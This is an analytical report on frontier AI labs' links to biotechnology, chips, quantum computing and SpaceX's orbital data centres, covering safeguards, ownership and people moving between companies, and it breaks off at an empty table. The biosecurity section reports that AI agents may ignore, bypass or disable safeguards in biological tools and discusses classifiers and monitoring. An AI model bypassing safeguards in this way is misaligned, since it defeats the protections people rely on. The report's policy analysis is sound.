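OpenAI first tried a specialised protein model, GPT-4b micro, which it described in 2025. It had trained the model for work with the biotechnology company Retro Biosciences. With GPT-6, protein design is part of the general product, and customers get designs while OpenAI keeps control of the model.

Google DeepMind built AlphaFold and published the code for the 2021 version, along with a database that now holds more than 200 million predicted protein structures. University groups and start-ups use both without asking Google for permission. Alphabet, Google's parent company, put much of its drug work into Isomorphic Labs, a separate company it created in 2021 to develop drugs with this technology. Isomorphic keeps its own work private. In early 2026 it unveiled a proprietary model that made large gains in predicting how proteins interact,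 according to Scientific American's *New protein-folding AI predicts the structures of 1 billion proteins*.

Control therefore depends more on what a company publishes than on which of its divisions did the work. AlphaFold spread because DeepMind released it. Isomorphic has not released its model, so it stays with Alphabet. AlphaFold 3 falls in between: its licence restricts who may use the trained parameters, so Anthropic excluded them from its experiment.

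Withholding a specialised model has only briefly kept others from building their own. Academic researchers built OpenFold3 as an open counterpart to AlphaFold 3, and five drug companies agreed to train it further on their private data (Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions*). Researchers at the nonprofit Biohub used its model, ESMFold2, to design binders against five targets of their own. OpenAI relied on ESMFold2 and two other published tools in its first laboratory test, so its results depended heavily on work it doesn't control.

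This could change if general models overtake the specialised ones. The internal model that beat RFdiffusion on one benchmark is a small sign that they might. Universities that now run protein-design models on their own machines might then rent access to one from a frontier lab.

### The dual-use problem and the laboratory

The first approved medicine built from a computer-designed protein was a COVID-19 vaccine, and researchers have used the same methods to neutralise snake venom in animals. To make vaccines, scientists study how viruses infect people and how immune systems respond. The same knowledge would be useful to a weapons programme, so a rule that blocked it entirely would also prevent the development of these medicines.

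Evaluators also have a harder job in biology than in cyber operations. The UK AI Security Institute can run a model against a simulated network and know within a day whether it got in. Evaluators can't responsibly ask people to make a biological weapon to test whether a model helps them. They use written questions, harmless laboratory tasks and computer exercises instead, and have to guess how well these predict a model's usefulness to someone making a weapon. Such trials take weeks or months, by which time the developer may have released a newer model.

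Laboratory work remains the main obstacle for someone who wants to use a model to cause harm. In the 153-participant trial mentioned earlier, AI help had no significant effect on whether people could complete the practical work. Automation may weaken this obstacle. OpenAI connected GPT-5 to a cloud laboratory owned by Ginkgo Bioworks, where robots run experiments that customers submit. GPT-5 designed six rounds of experiments, receiving the measurements from each round before proposing the next. A customer of such a laboratory needs much less practical skill, but the operator can see the order and refuse it.

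### The labs' safeguards

The leading labs set their own capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they commit to stronger protections. OpenAI's "High" threshold in biology covers a model that could meaningfully help a novice create a known threat, and its "Critical" threshold covers one that could help an expert create a new threat. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each applied stronger protections to a model without proof that it had crossed a threshold, because they couldn't rule it out. The labs also judge their own models against the thresholds, with help from outside testers.

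Classifiers are separate programs that check questions and answers and block those that look hazardous. OpenAI turned off its biological classifiers so that the biosecurity group SecureBio could test the model without them. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the model beat every earlier model on three of four knowledge tests. It could also reproduce published biological AI tools and run protein-design projects. The classifiers limit how customers can use these abilities but don't remove the abilities from the model, so they offer no protection against someone who steals it.

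Blocking also hinders legitimate scientists, so the labs give some of them vetted access. OpenAI offers its life-sciences model, GPT-Rosalind, only to customers who qualify. A vaccine researcher's access may depend on whether a company with commercial interests in the same field judges their institution trustworthy.

Labs designed many of these safeguards for conversations, and they are less suited to agents that operate other software. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, distinguishes two risks from such agents in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (31 July 2026). Agents can lower the barrier to entry, because someone who couldn't choose or run a specialised tool can ask an agent to do it. They can also increase the maximum possible harm by helping experts do things that would otherwise be impractical.

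The Forum says safeguards built into a single biological tool probably won't be enough, because experiments suggest that agents may ignore, bypass or disable them. It suggests combining protections in the model, the software that runs the agent, the tools and the surrounding infrastructure. For riskier work, these could include extra authorisation, logs and human review. Monitoring would have to cover the whole sequence of actions, since each step may look harmless on its own.

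These proposals are sensible, but the brief is preliminary and binds nobody. It contains no test results from the Forum itself and sets no level of risk at which a member should stop. It also concedes that frontier developers can't monitor the wider collection of biological tools.

### Whether having few developers makes safeguards easier

Concentrated development has practical advantages. A handful of companies can agree on common tests and warn each other about suspicious customers, and a government that wants stronger classifiers has only a few companies to persuade. If hundreds of organisations offered models of the same quality, a customer refused by one could try another.

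Open biological models weaken much of this argument. Anyone could download the tools that designed proteins and predicted structures in Anthropic's experiment. A trained specialist can run them without help from OpenAI or Anthropic, so restrictions on frontier models do little to stop that person.

Restrictions matter more for people without the training. Claude supplied the judgement that connected the free tools, and a novice would find that hard to replace. The concentration of frontier AI therefore makes this important safeguard easier, but only while closed models are much better at this work than open-weight ones. Epoch AI estimated a gap of six to seven months for cyber tasks, and the gap in biology could be longer or shorter. The Forum warns that users could modify open-weight models to get round their safeguards.

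Checks on physical materials don't depend on that gap. Someone who wants to make a designed protein usually orders the DNA that encodes it, and the supplier can screen the order whichever model produced the design. The Forum reports that updated screening software catches some sequences that AI has altered, but suppliers will have to keep improving it. Screening works best if every supplier does it, since a customer can otherwise go to one that doesn't. In June 2026 an open letter called for mandatory screening and record-keeping of orders.

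## Google and SpaceX: AI labs inside companies with other strategic technologies

Alphabet, Google's parent company, and SpaceX each own a frontier lab along with other technologies that governments consider strategic. Alphabet has its own AI chips, a quantum computing group and the drug company Isomorphic Labs. SpaceX has rockets, satellites and some of the largest AI data centres in the world. Each company's management can move people, money and hardware between the lab and the other businesses without negotiating with anyone outside. Google has published several cases in which AI improved its chips or quantum computing. At SpaceX, the clearest transfers so far involve money, and the biggest technical project, data centres in orbit, is still mostly a plan.

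### Google's chips and the AI that helps design them

Most of a language model's computing time goes to multiplying large tables of numbers. Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), in use since 2015, sends the numbers through a grid of small multipliers that pass results directly to their neighbours, so the chip needs to access its slower memory less often. Broadcom helps Google design TPUs, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan.

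Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute, and about three quarters of that comes from its own TPU chips. Epoch AI credits TPUs for Google's lead over Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, but cautions that H100-equivalents, the unit used to compare compute, ignore differences in memory and software. DeepMind has to share these chips with Google's cloud business, which Google says gets about half of its machine-learning compute. Epoch AI notes that the cloud business uses its share both to serve Gemini to companies and to rent chips to outside customers.

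AI has helped to design TPUs for several generations. AlphaChip, which Google researchers described in *Nature* in 2021, places large blocks of circuitry on a chip one at a time and is scored on how short and uncongested the wires between them are. Google reported in 2024 that AlphaChip had placed 10 blocks on one TPU, with wires 3.2% shorter than in human experts' layouts, and 25 blocks on a later one, with wires 6.2% shorter. Some outside chip designers dispute how good the method is. A group at the University of California, San Diego, found that it did not consistently beat conventional software, and Google replied that the group had skipped the training on earlier chips that makes AlphaChip work.

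AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, is a better example of what frontier models can do than AlphaChip, which is a specialised system. Gemini writes many variants of a program, automatic tests score them, and the best ones become the starting point for the next round. AlphaEvolve found unnecessary bits in an arithmetic circuit, and Google's engineers checked the change and put it into a forthcoming TPU. It also made one of the calculations used to train Gemini 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%.

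This is a small version of the feedback loop that Korinek and Vipra describe, in which a model improves the chips and code that will produce its successor. A 1% saving would not put Google far ahead of its competitors. But the result is more than a year old, and Google has little commercial reason to publish a much larger one.

### Quantum computing and the estimate for breaking encryption

Quantum computers store information in qubits, which can hold combinations of 0 and 1 but are easily disturbed. Good superconducting qubits, the kind Google uses, make an error roughly once in a thousand operations, and breaking encryption takes tens of millions of operations. Engineers therefore combine many physical qubits into one more reliable logical qubit. They measure groups of physical qubits about a million times a second, and a program called a decoder uses the results to identify which qubits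 have errors.

AI's main contribution has been to decoding. In November 2024, Google DeepMind and Google's quantum group published a neural-network decoder, AlphaQubit, in *Nature*. They trained it first on simulated errors and then on data from one of Google's processors. It made 6% fewer mistakes than the most accurate existing method, which is impractically slow, and 30% fewer than a faster standard method. AlphaQubit was too slow to keep up with a running machine, but a successor that Google's researchers described in December 2025 can decode medium-sized logical qubits in real time.

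A better decoder reduces the number of physical qubits that each logical qubit needs. In December 2024 Google's quantum group reported that the error rate on its Willow chip fell by about half with each step up in the size of the logical qubit. The group calculated that, at that rate, reaching one error per million cycles would take 1,457 physical qubits per logical qubit.

Google's latest published estimate of what an attacker would need assumes considerably better hardware than that. *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (Babbush and Neven, 2026) gives two designs for breaking 256-bit elliptic-curve cryptography. One uses fewer than 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, the operations that mostly determine the running time. The other uses fewer than 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million Toffoli gates. Either would fit on a machine with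 fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, about a twentieth of earlier estimates. This allows roughly 350 to 420 physical qubits for each logical one.

Babbush and Neven expect the attack to take a few minutes, while Physics World reports 18 minutes, potentially less. The difference matters for Bitcoin, whose transactions take about ten minutes on average, because an attacker who finished within that time could forge a payment before the real one was confirmed. Google researcher Craig Gidney estimated in 2025 that a quantum computer with fewer than a million qubits could break 2,048-bit RSA in less than a week.

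Willow has 105 qubits, so the elliptic-curve attack needs a machine almost 5,000 times as large. Google's researchers warn against assuming that this gap will close gradually, since progress comes from overcoming particular obstacles to scaling. Google set a 2029 deadline for moving to post-quantum cryptography. OpenAI and Anthropic set theirs for the first half of 2027 after finding their own weaknesses.

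Google consulted the US government before publishing and kept the attack circuits secret. Instead, it released a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that lets outsiders confirm that Google has circuits of the stated size without learning how they work. A similar method might work for the weaknesses that OpenAI and Anthropic found, which the public knows about mainly through official statements. This would be harder if even naming the target would help attackers.

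Google's account contains no evidence that AI helped shrink the attack. AlphaChip, AlphaEvolve and AlphaQubit are documented transfers, since Google has named the tool, the team that used it and the result. The only documented link between Google's AI work and the attack estimate is that the same company owns both. The same is true of the cryptography research that Google reportedly slowed at the NSA's request. Google develops AI and also works on quantum methods that could break elliptic-curve cryptography. Its management could combine the two, but there is no public evidence that it has.

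### SpaceX's purchase of xAI

SpaceX acquired xAI on 2 February 2026. Elon Musk controlled both companies, and xAI had already bought his social network, X, in March 2025. SpaceX paid for xAI in shares. According to press reports at the time, the deal valued xAI at $250 billion and SpaceX at $1 trillion, which would have given xAI's owners a fifth of the combined company. Neither company was publicly traded and Musk was on both sides of the deal, so the valuations are weak evidence of what an independent buyer would have paid.

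SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before the company went public that June, explains the merger as a way to combine launch and satellite communications with AI development. SpaceX expects to use its satellite factories and rockets to build and launch large numbers of orbiting AI data centres, which its Starlink satellites would connect to users on the ground.

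The accounts suggest another reason, which is that xAI needed money.

| Segment, 2025 | Revenue | Operating profit or loss | Capital spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space (mainly launches) | $4.1 billion | –$0.7 billion | $3.8 billion |
| Connectivity (mainly Starlink) | $11.4 billion | $4.4 billion | $4.2 billion |
| AI (including X) | $3.2 billion | –$6.4 billion | $12.7 billion |

SpaceX lost $2.6 billion in 2025, but would have made an operating profit of about $3.8 billion without its AI segment. In the first quarter of 2026, AI accounted for about three quarters of the company's capital spending. Money has therefore moved from a strategic technology into a frontier lab, the opposite of the usual direction of spillover. SpaceX's stock market listing was expected to raise another $74 billion, and the company listed AI infrastructure first among its uses for the money.

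After the listing, Musk alone would control SpaceX, with about 82.4% of the votes, although he owns less than half the shares. His special shares have ten votes each, and ordinary shares have one. Holders of the special shares also elect a majority of the board. Stock-exchange rules exempt companies controlled in this way from having a majority of independent directors, and SpaceX intended to use the exemption. Control is shared at Anthropic, by seven founders and a trust, and at Alphabet, where founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin have long had just over half the votes between them.

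The US government depends heavily on SpaceX, whether or not any agency uses the models built by SpaceXAI, the company's AI lab. In 2025 SpaceX launched 11 of the 12 medium and heavy national security missions and all five American crew and cargo missions to the International Space Station. Since 2023 it has carried more than 80% of the mass launched to orbit worldwide each year. It also runs Starshield, a secure satellite network for US government customers.

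### Data centres in orbit

On 25 November 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which allocates radio frequencies in the United States, allowed SpaceX to launch up to a million data-centre satellites, called Starmind. Each would measure 70 to 75 metres and orbit at 500 to 1,002 kilometres, according to Szondy (2026), in *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*. SpaceX told investors that it could start deploying them as early as 2028. The FCC requires only one satellite in orbit by November 2033, then a tenth of them by 2035, half by 2038 and the rest by 2040, according to Smith (2026), in *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers*.

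The main attraction of putting data centres in orbit is power. On Earth, a new data centre may wait years for a grid connection. A satellite that follows the line between day and night gets almost constant sunlight, and SpaceX calculates that a solar panel there produces more than five times as much energy as one of the same size on the ground. Sunlight in orbit delivers about 1,360 watts per square metre. A panel that converts 30% of it produces about 400 watts per square metre, so 100 kilowatts of chips, roughly the load of one modern server rack, need about 250 square metres of panels.

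Cooling chips in orbit is difficult because there is no air or water to carry heat away, so a satellite can only radiate it. It radiates a power of *P* = *εσAT*⁴, where *A* is the radiating area, *T* the temperature in kelvin, *σ* a physical constant and *ε* a measure of how well the surface radiates. A radiator at 27°C that emits from both sides sheds about 830 watts per square metre, ignoring the heat it absorbs from the Sun and Earth. The same 100 kilowatts of chips would therefore need about 120 square metres of radiator. Because radiated power rises with the fourth power of temperature, running the radiator at 77°C would nearly halve the area, but the chips would have to withstand the heat.

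SpaceX aims for more than 100 kilowatts of computing power per tonne of satellite. For every 100 kilowatts, the solar panels, radiators, chips, frame, thrusters and communications equipment would together have to weigh no more than a tonne, which is very light for so much equipment.

SpaceX aims to launch 100 gigawatts of computing a year, about 50 times OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025. That means launching a million tonnes a year. By March 2026 SpaceX had launched about 7,400 tonnes in its history. Starship, its new fully reusable rocket, is meant to carry 100 tonnes per flight at first, so meeting the goal would take 10,000 launches a year, or 27 a day. A later version with twice the capacity would halve that. When SpaceX filed its prospectus in June, Starship had made 12 test flights and the company expected it to begin delivering payloads later in the year.

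Whether orbital computing is profitable depends largely on launch cost. NASA estimated that the first Falcon 9 cost about $2,700 per kilogram launched, against a historical average of $18,500. At the Falcon 9 price, launching a kilowatt of computing would cost $27,000 if it weighed 10 kilograms. A kilowatt of electricity on Earth costs about $3,500 over five years at 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, so the savings from free sunlight would cover only a small part of the launch cost. SpaceX wants Starship to cut the historical average by at least 99%, to $185 a kilogram or less. Launch would then cost at most $1,850 per kilowatt, less than the electricity, and orbital computing could be profitable as long as the panels and radiators were cheap too. When Google announced its own orbital computing research, Project Suncatcher, in 2025, it estimated a similar threshold of about $200 a kilogram and thought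 prices might fall that far by the mid-2030s.

Engineers also can't easily replace a failed chip in orbit. SpaceX plans to test hardware thoroughly on the ground and shift work away from satellites that fail. It mainly intends to use the satellites to run models for users. This work is easier to divide among satellites than training, in which thousands of chips constantly exchange results.

Reuters' *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026) quotes SpaceX's warning to investors. Companies have to disclose such risks and gain legal protection by doing so, so the warning is weaker evidence against the plan than it sounds. The calculations are a better reason for doubt. A few demonstration satellites by 2030 seem likely, but deploying 100 gigawatts a year would require a cheap Starship, very light satellites and launches around the clock.

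Musk has a personal stake in trying. About 302 million of his shares, worth some $41 billion at the listing price, vest only if SpaceX reaches certain market values and completes data centres beyond Earth that can deliver 100 terawatts of compute a year. That is a thousand times the 100-gigawatt goal. He can vote those shares before they vest.

Astronomers and space-safety groups objected to the plan because it could cause collisions, pollute the atmosphere as satellites burn up, and interfere with telescopes. The FCC replied that effects on astronomy and the environment were outside its jurisdiction. The American Astronomical Society pointed out that no other licensing agency can consider the harm to optical astronomy. Nine companies plan to build orbital data centres, but Smith reports that only SpaceX's application has been approved so far.

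### Renting data centres to Anthropic and Google

SpaceX has more computing power on the ground than it uses for its own model, Grok. In May 2026 it agreed to rent some to Anthropic, about three months after Musk called that company "evil" (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*). Google also agreed to rent some within weeks. The third tenant, Reflection, is an Nvidia-backed start-up that develops open models, according to Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026). SpaceX's prospectus gives the terms of Anthropic's deal, and Memphis Flyer took the terms of Google's from another SpaceX filing.

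| Tenant | Chips | Monthly rent | Term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | About 325,000 Nvidia processors | $1.25 billion | To May 2029 |
| Google | About 110,000 Nvidia processors | $920 million | October 2026 to June 2029 |
| Reflection | Not stated | $150 million | July 2026 to 2029 |

Google pays about $8,400 a month for each processor and Anthropic about $3,800. Google is probably getting newer chips, which can do more than twice the work of an H100, so the price difference for the same amount of computing may be smaller.

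The simplest reason for these deals is income. Fortune (2026) calculates that the Anthropic and Google leases could bring in about $26 billion a year, more than SpaceX's entire 2025 revenue, and help to justify a $1.8 trillion valuation while orbital data centres and Mars are years away. In the third quarter of 2026, AI already accounted for $7.56 billion of SpaceX's $14.6 billion revenue, compared with $5.25 billion for the segment that includes Starlink (Gerut, 2026). At the full rate, Anthropic's rent for that quarter would be $3.75 billion, about half of the AI revenue and a quarter of the total.

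Google's decision to rent is more surprising, because it owns more AI compute than anyone. According to Baxtel, Google said it needed the extra capacity because demand for Gemini Enterprise, its AI service for businesses, had been stronger than expected. SpaceX had processors available sooner than Google could install enough of its own.

These leases make it harder to think of the labs as separate competitors. SpaceXAI's Grok competes with Claude and Gemini, but its parent, SpaceX, earns more when Anthropic and Google need more compute. Google was already Anthropic's shareholder, supplier and competitor, and now both lease compute from SpaceX, in which Google invested in 2015. The companies still compete on models, and Anthropic and Google keep ownership of their models and data. But SpaceX can probably infer something about a rival's plans from how much capacity the rival wants and when.

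SpaceX also has some power over its tenants' supply of compute. After the first three months, either side can end the Anthropic agreement with 90 days' notice. The same notice applies to Google's lease after 31 December 2026. SpaceX told investors that this would allow it to take the capacity back for its own projects. Ninety days is a short time to replace 325,000 processors in a tight market. If Musk took them back for Grok or to hurt a competitor, Anthropic would lose a substantial part of its compute, and other suppliers would know it was desperate for more.

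But the dependence is mutual, because Musk would give up a quarter of SpaceX's revenue if he cut Anthropic off. Fortune notes that tenants can also leave if someone offers cheaper capacity. Meta was reportedly discussing a lease with Anthropic worth up to $10 billion over two years. For now, SpaceX's revenue from the deal probably protects Anthropic better than the contract. That protection would weaken if SpaceX found other customers or Grok became much more successful.

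### The case for integration and the case against it

Integration can save time. SpaceX had the first part of Colossus running in 122 days and the first part of Colossus 2 in 91, and it says the industry norm for a 100-megawatt site is two years. This comparison overstates SpaceX's advantage because the first Colossus reused an existing factory building, while the benchmark is for new sites. Even so, building quickly gave SpaceX capacity to rent out when others had none.

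Secure chip supply is a stronger argument for Google than for SpaceX. TPUs have let Google train frontier models without relying wholly on Nvidia, though it still depends on TSMC. SpaceX buys Nvidia chips. It has joined Tesla and Intel in Terafab, a project to manufacture chips on a very large scale, but by June the partners had agreed only on a general framework, not a timetable or budget.

The best argument for integration is that it can fund research that takes many years to pay off. Google has funded quantum computing with advertising revenue for more than a decade, which a company with only quantum revenue could hardly have done. SpaceX spent $3 billion developing Starship in 2025 although its launch business was losing money. Common ownership also gives specialists a reason to work together. DeepMind's researchers could train AlphaQubit on data from Google's own quantum processors,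 while an outside lab would have had to negotiate for access. But such cooperation doesn't strictly require common ownership, since the quantum group could have published its data or contracted with another lab, although that would have been slower.

One person's decision can affect several technologies at once. In June 2025, during a public quarrel with President Trump, Musk announced that SpaceX would retire Dragon, the only American spacecraft then regularly carrying astronauts to the space station. He reversed himself within hours. In 2022 Musk, a private individual, refused a Ukrainian request to extend Starlink coverage to Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. Since the merger, his control of SpaceX has also extended to a frontier lab and the data centres on which two of its competitors partly rely.

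The government also has power over SpaceX through contracts, launch licences and radio frequencies, so the company may find it hard to refuse the government's requests about AI. Regulators, in turn, may be reluctant to be strict with the company's AI lab because the government needs SpaceX's launches. This is speculative, but neither problem would arise as easily if the lab and the rockets had different owners.

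A financial failure in one part of the company could also spread to the others. Gerut cites forecasts that SpaceX's capital spending will rise from about $70 billion in 2026 to $197 billion in 2028, and its debt from about $51 billion in 2025 to $350 billion in 2029. If demand for AI computing fell, SpaceX, which launches most American military satellites, would have to service that debt with much less rental income. The government would probably have to rescue the launch business, and might have to rescue the rest of the company to do so.

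Both companies could favour their own businesses over rivals that depend on them. Google decides how to divide scarce TPUs between DeepMind and cloud customers such as Anthropic. Companies that want to compete with Starmind may have to buy launches from SpaceX, which could put its own satellites first. There is no public evidence that either company has treated a rival unfairly in this way, and the leases show that rental income can matter more to a company than holding back a competitor. The risk is greater in launch, where customers have fewer alternatives than in cloud computing.

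Google's form of integration looks easier to defend than SpaceX's. Its technical benefits are documented, and governments do not depend on its chips or quantum computers as they do on SpaceX's rockets. Most of the technical benefit for SpaceX depends on orbital data centres that may never be economical, while the concentration of control already exists. A launch company and an AI lab could also cooperate by contract, as SpaceX does with Anthropic.

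## People and money moving from AI labs into other technologies

Alphabet and SpaceX can transfer engineers internally from AI to other technologies. At other frontier labs, people take part-time government posts, invest their own money in other fields, or resign to start companies. The labs also receive money, some of it from foreign governments that back several competitors at once.

### What researchers know that papers leave out

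In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to build a new kind of gas laser. The design was public, but he found no laboratory that had built a working laser from written sources alone. All the successful laboratories had been in personal contact with people who already had one.

Training a large model involves similar knowledge. Because full-size training runs are expensive, engineers test changes on small models and then judge which ones will still help at full size. Ricursive Intelligence's *Introducing Ripple-65B Preview, a Frontier Open-Weight Model* reports that one published technique improved small models but did nothing for a model with 4 billion parameters, so the company dropped it. Another change started to help only at 4 billion. Papers seldom report failures like the first, so a researcher who has seen many of them knows things that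 a rival can't look up.

The problem is worse in laboratory science, according to Liam Fedus, who left OpenAI to co-found Periodic Labs. In an interview covered in 机器之心's *ChatGPT共同创造者Liam Fedus：数学之后，AI该去实验室了* (2026), he said that "we synthesised this material" can hide a million choices. Two groups can do the same experiment and reach different conclusions, and almost nobody publishes negative results. Periodic tried having its scientists wear cameras in the laboratory to record what they did. The scientists didn't much like it, and now record voice notes and upload their notebooks.

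Departing researchers also take their contacts with them. Fedus's first investor was Peter Deng, a former OpenAI colleague who had moved to the venture firm Felicis. According to *Top OpenAI, Google Brain researchers set off a $300M VC frenzy* (Bort, 2025), Deng texted Fedus when he heard that Fedus had resigned, and during a walk he agreed to invest. The company did not yet have a name or a bank account.

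AI labs have few legal means of stopping employees from taking what they know to other companies. California law voids most agreements not to work for a competitor. Trade-secret law protects confidential files and methods, and in 2025 xAI sued a former engineer whom it accused of taking files to OpenAI. But even if a court orders files deleted, a former employee may still remember which experiments failed.

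### Periodic Labs and materials

At OpenAI, Fedus helped create ChatGPT and ran post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a usable assistant. His co-founder, Ekin Dogus Cubuk, led materials and chemistry research at Google DeepMind. They started Periodic in 2025 to build AI systems that run their own experiments. Their main goal is a better superconductor. Superconductors carry electricity without resistance, but the known ones have to be kept very cold.

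To train ChatGPT, people chose the better of two answers, a second model learned to predict their choices, and the chatbot learned to give answers that the second model scored highly. Fedus thinks this mostly teaches style and intent and does little for correctness. Periodic uses the same method but replaces the human preferences with experimental results, according to Contrary Research's *Periodic Labs*, a profile from a venture capital firm. A model reads the literature and runs simulations to narrow down candidate materials. The laboratory mixes and heats powders to make the most promising ones, then measures the results, and the measurements go back into training. Because Fedus helped develop the original method, this is an especially direct example of people carrying expertise from AI labs into another technology.

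Periodic raised $300 million in its first round. Periodic's law firm, Wilson Sonsini (2025), names Andreessen Horowitz as the lead investor, while Bort names Felicis; the law firm is more likely to be right. Other investors included Nvidia, DST Global, Accel, Jeff Bezos, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Jeff Dean, then one of Google's most senior AI researchers. Fedus had publicly suggested that OpenAI would invest, but it didn't. Contrary Research puts the company's value at $1.3 billion after that round, and reports talks in March 2026 about raising another $500 million at a $7 billion valuation.

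More than 20 researchers left Meta, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other companies to join Periodic Labs within weeks, according to ETCentric's *AI Startup Periodic Labs Raises $300M for Scientific Research* (2025). They included Alexandre Passos, who had worked on OpenAI's first reasoning models.

Periodic's first model, Neon, came out in September 2026. It has about a trillion parameters and interprets X-ray diffraction patterns, which scientists use to identify the materials they have made. X-rays bounce off the regular layers of atoms in a crystal, and the angles at which they emerge show how far apart the layers are. Neon beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a test that Periodic built.

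This step towards a superconductor matters because misread patterns have caused trouble before. In 2023 Cubuk co-wrote a paper on a robotic laboratory that reported making 41 new compounds. Other chemists re-examined the data and argued that none was new, partly because the automated analysis had misidentified the products. If a laboratory trains its model on its own measurements, such errors would end up in the training data.

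Periodic had paying customers in the semiconductor industry by March 2026, but it has not announced a new superconductor. Its method would also suit military materials. A competitor, Radical AI, has a US Air Force contract to look for alloys for hypersonic flight, and the venture arm of the defence company RTX led its first big funding round.

### Ricursive Intelligence and chip design

Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini created AlphaChip, Google's chip-layout system. They were also early employees of Anthropic, according to TechCrunch's *How Ricursive Intelligence raised $335M at a $4B valuation in 4 months*. They launched Ricursive in December 2025, after raising $35 million in a round led by Sequoia. In January 2026 they raised another $300 million at a $4 billion valuation. Latham & Watkins (2026), a law firm that worked on the deal, lists Lightspeed as the lead investor, with Nvidia,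 DST Global and Felicis among the others. All four of these investors also have stakes in Periodic.

Ricursive wants to automate chip design so that many more companies can order custom chips. So far it has announced a design platform and a language model, but no finished chip. The platform runs on a private version of the model, and Ricursive has published the parameters of a general version, Ripple-65B Preview. Ripple scored 80.5 on a test of command-line work by AI agents. A much larger open-weight model from Reflection, one of SpaceX's tenants, scored 80.1.

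Ricursive says Ripple cost $32 million in total, including failed experiments, which is plausible. The usual estimate for training is six operations per parameter for each token, or word fragment, of text, so training Ripple's 65 billion parameters on 12 trillion tokens would take about 4.7 × 10²⁴ operations. At the 40% efficiency that Ricursive reports, H100s would need about 3.3 million chip-hours. That would cost $10 million at $3 an hour, leaving $22 million for everything else. Ricursive's claim that Ripple cost a tenth as much as Reflection's model is weaker, because the company seems to assume that Reflection spent two full months of its $150 million monthly rent on that model.

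The total is also about a twentieth of the 10²⁶ operations at which California's AI law starts to apply. A small team with the right experience can therefore train a strong coding model well below that threshold and release it to everyone.

Chip design may be harder to enter. 虎嗅网's *RSI 的新闭环* (2026), a survey of the field, argues that the main barrier is data, since real designs mostly stay inside chip companies. Those companies may see Ricursive as a competitor and refuse to share them. The frontier labs are also designing chips themselves. OpenAI and Broadcom took about nine months to get an AI chip called Jalapeño ready for manufacture, while a whole design cycle usually takes 18 to 24 months.

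A third company may compete with both start-ups. In August 2026, Jeff Dean left Google after almost 27 years to found Discovery Loop with three senior colleagues, Sanjay Ghemawat, Quoc Le and Oriol Vinyals. The company will first automate research on its own algorithms, then extend the approach to chip design, biology and materials, according to 刘 (2026) in *“只失业了一秒钟”，Jeff Dean离开谷歌后首谈创业*. Google's parent company tried to keep all four but failed. Google then invested in the start-up and agreed to provide it with cloud computing. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Jeff Dean's Discovery Loop raises a $1.2B seed to automate research* that the company had raised $1.2 billion by December.

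### Technology executives in the Army Reserve

On 13 June 2025 the US Army commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in a new reserve unit, Detachment 201, to advise it on adopting commercial technology faster. They were Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer; Bob McGrew, a former OpenAI chief research officer who was then advising the start-up Thinking Machines Lab; Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer; and Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the defence software company Palantir. They were to serve about 120 hours a year, some of them remotely.

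The Army said they would not work on projects involving their employers, share information with them, or take part in anything that might financially benefit themselves or their companies. Federal law also makes it a crime for officials, including many part-time ones, to take part in a particular government matter that affects their own or their employer's finances, unless they have a waiver. The law easily covers contract awards but has much less effect on general advice, such as telling the Army to buy more commercial AI, which could help all four companies without naming any of them.

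Critics focused on this problem. Three days after the ceremony, the Defense Department announced a contract with OpenAI worth up to $200 million, and Palantir was already a major Army supplier. There is no evidence that the new officers influenced either relationship, but outsiders can't easily check whether the rules are followed. The rules also have the same weakness as trade-secret law, because an executive can keep every document confidential and still return to work with a much better idea of what the Army will want to buy.

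Some soldiers also resented the rank, which most officers need more than fifteen years to reach. The Army has long commissioned doctors and lawyers directly, but those officers mostly practise their profession in uniform. Giving advice doesn't obviously require a commission. The Defense Innovation Board, a civilian panel that Schmidt chaired for its first few years, had been advising the Pentagon since 2016.

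Three weeks of part-time service a year is probably too little to transfer much technical skill to the Army. The contacts matter more, since the officers learn whom to call in the Pentagon and senior commanders learn whom to call at the labs.

### Executives who invest in other technologies

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has put much of his own money into other strategic technologies. In 2021 he invested $375 million in Helion, a company trying to generate electricity from nuclear fusion, and he chaired its board for years. He also chaired Oklo, which is developing small fission reactors. In January 2026 he helped to launch Merge Labs, which is working on brain-computer interfaces and hopes to connect to neurons with molecules and ultrasound rather than implants in brain tissue. OpenAI was one of its first investors. (Elon Musk's Neuralink, which does implant electrodes, has a similar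 position beside xAI.)

These investments matter more to OpenAI because it needs a great deal of electricity. Altman left Oklo's board in 2025 and Helion's in March 2026 so that the companies could explore deals with OpenAI. He no longer represents the companies in negotiations, but he still has a financial interest in them. He received no shares in OpenAI when it restructured in 2025, so a contract too generous to Helion could have benefited him more than one that was good for OpenAI. OpenAI's other directors are the main safeguard against this conflict of interest.

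Retro Biosciences received both money from Sam Altman and technology from OpenAI. Altman had invested $180 million in Retro when OpenAI trained the protein model GPT-4b micro for it. OpenAI said that Altman was not directly involved and that it makes such decisions independently of his investments. That may well be true, but few start-ups without such a backer have had a frontier lab train a model for their research.

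### Gulf state funds in competing labs

Abu Dhabi's state fund Mubadala and the AI company G42 set up the investment company MGX in 2024. MGX's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates. MGX has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Other Gulf governments have invested in some of the same labs.

| Lab | Gulf state investors | Who controls the board |
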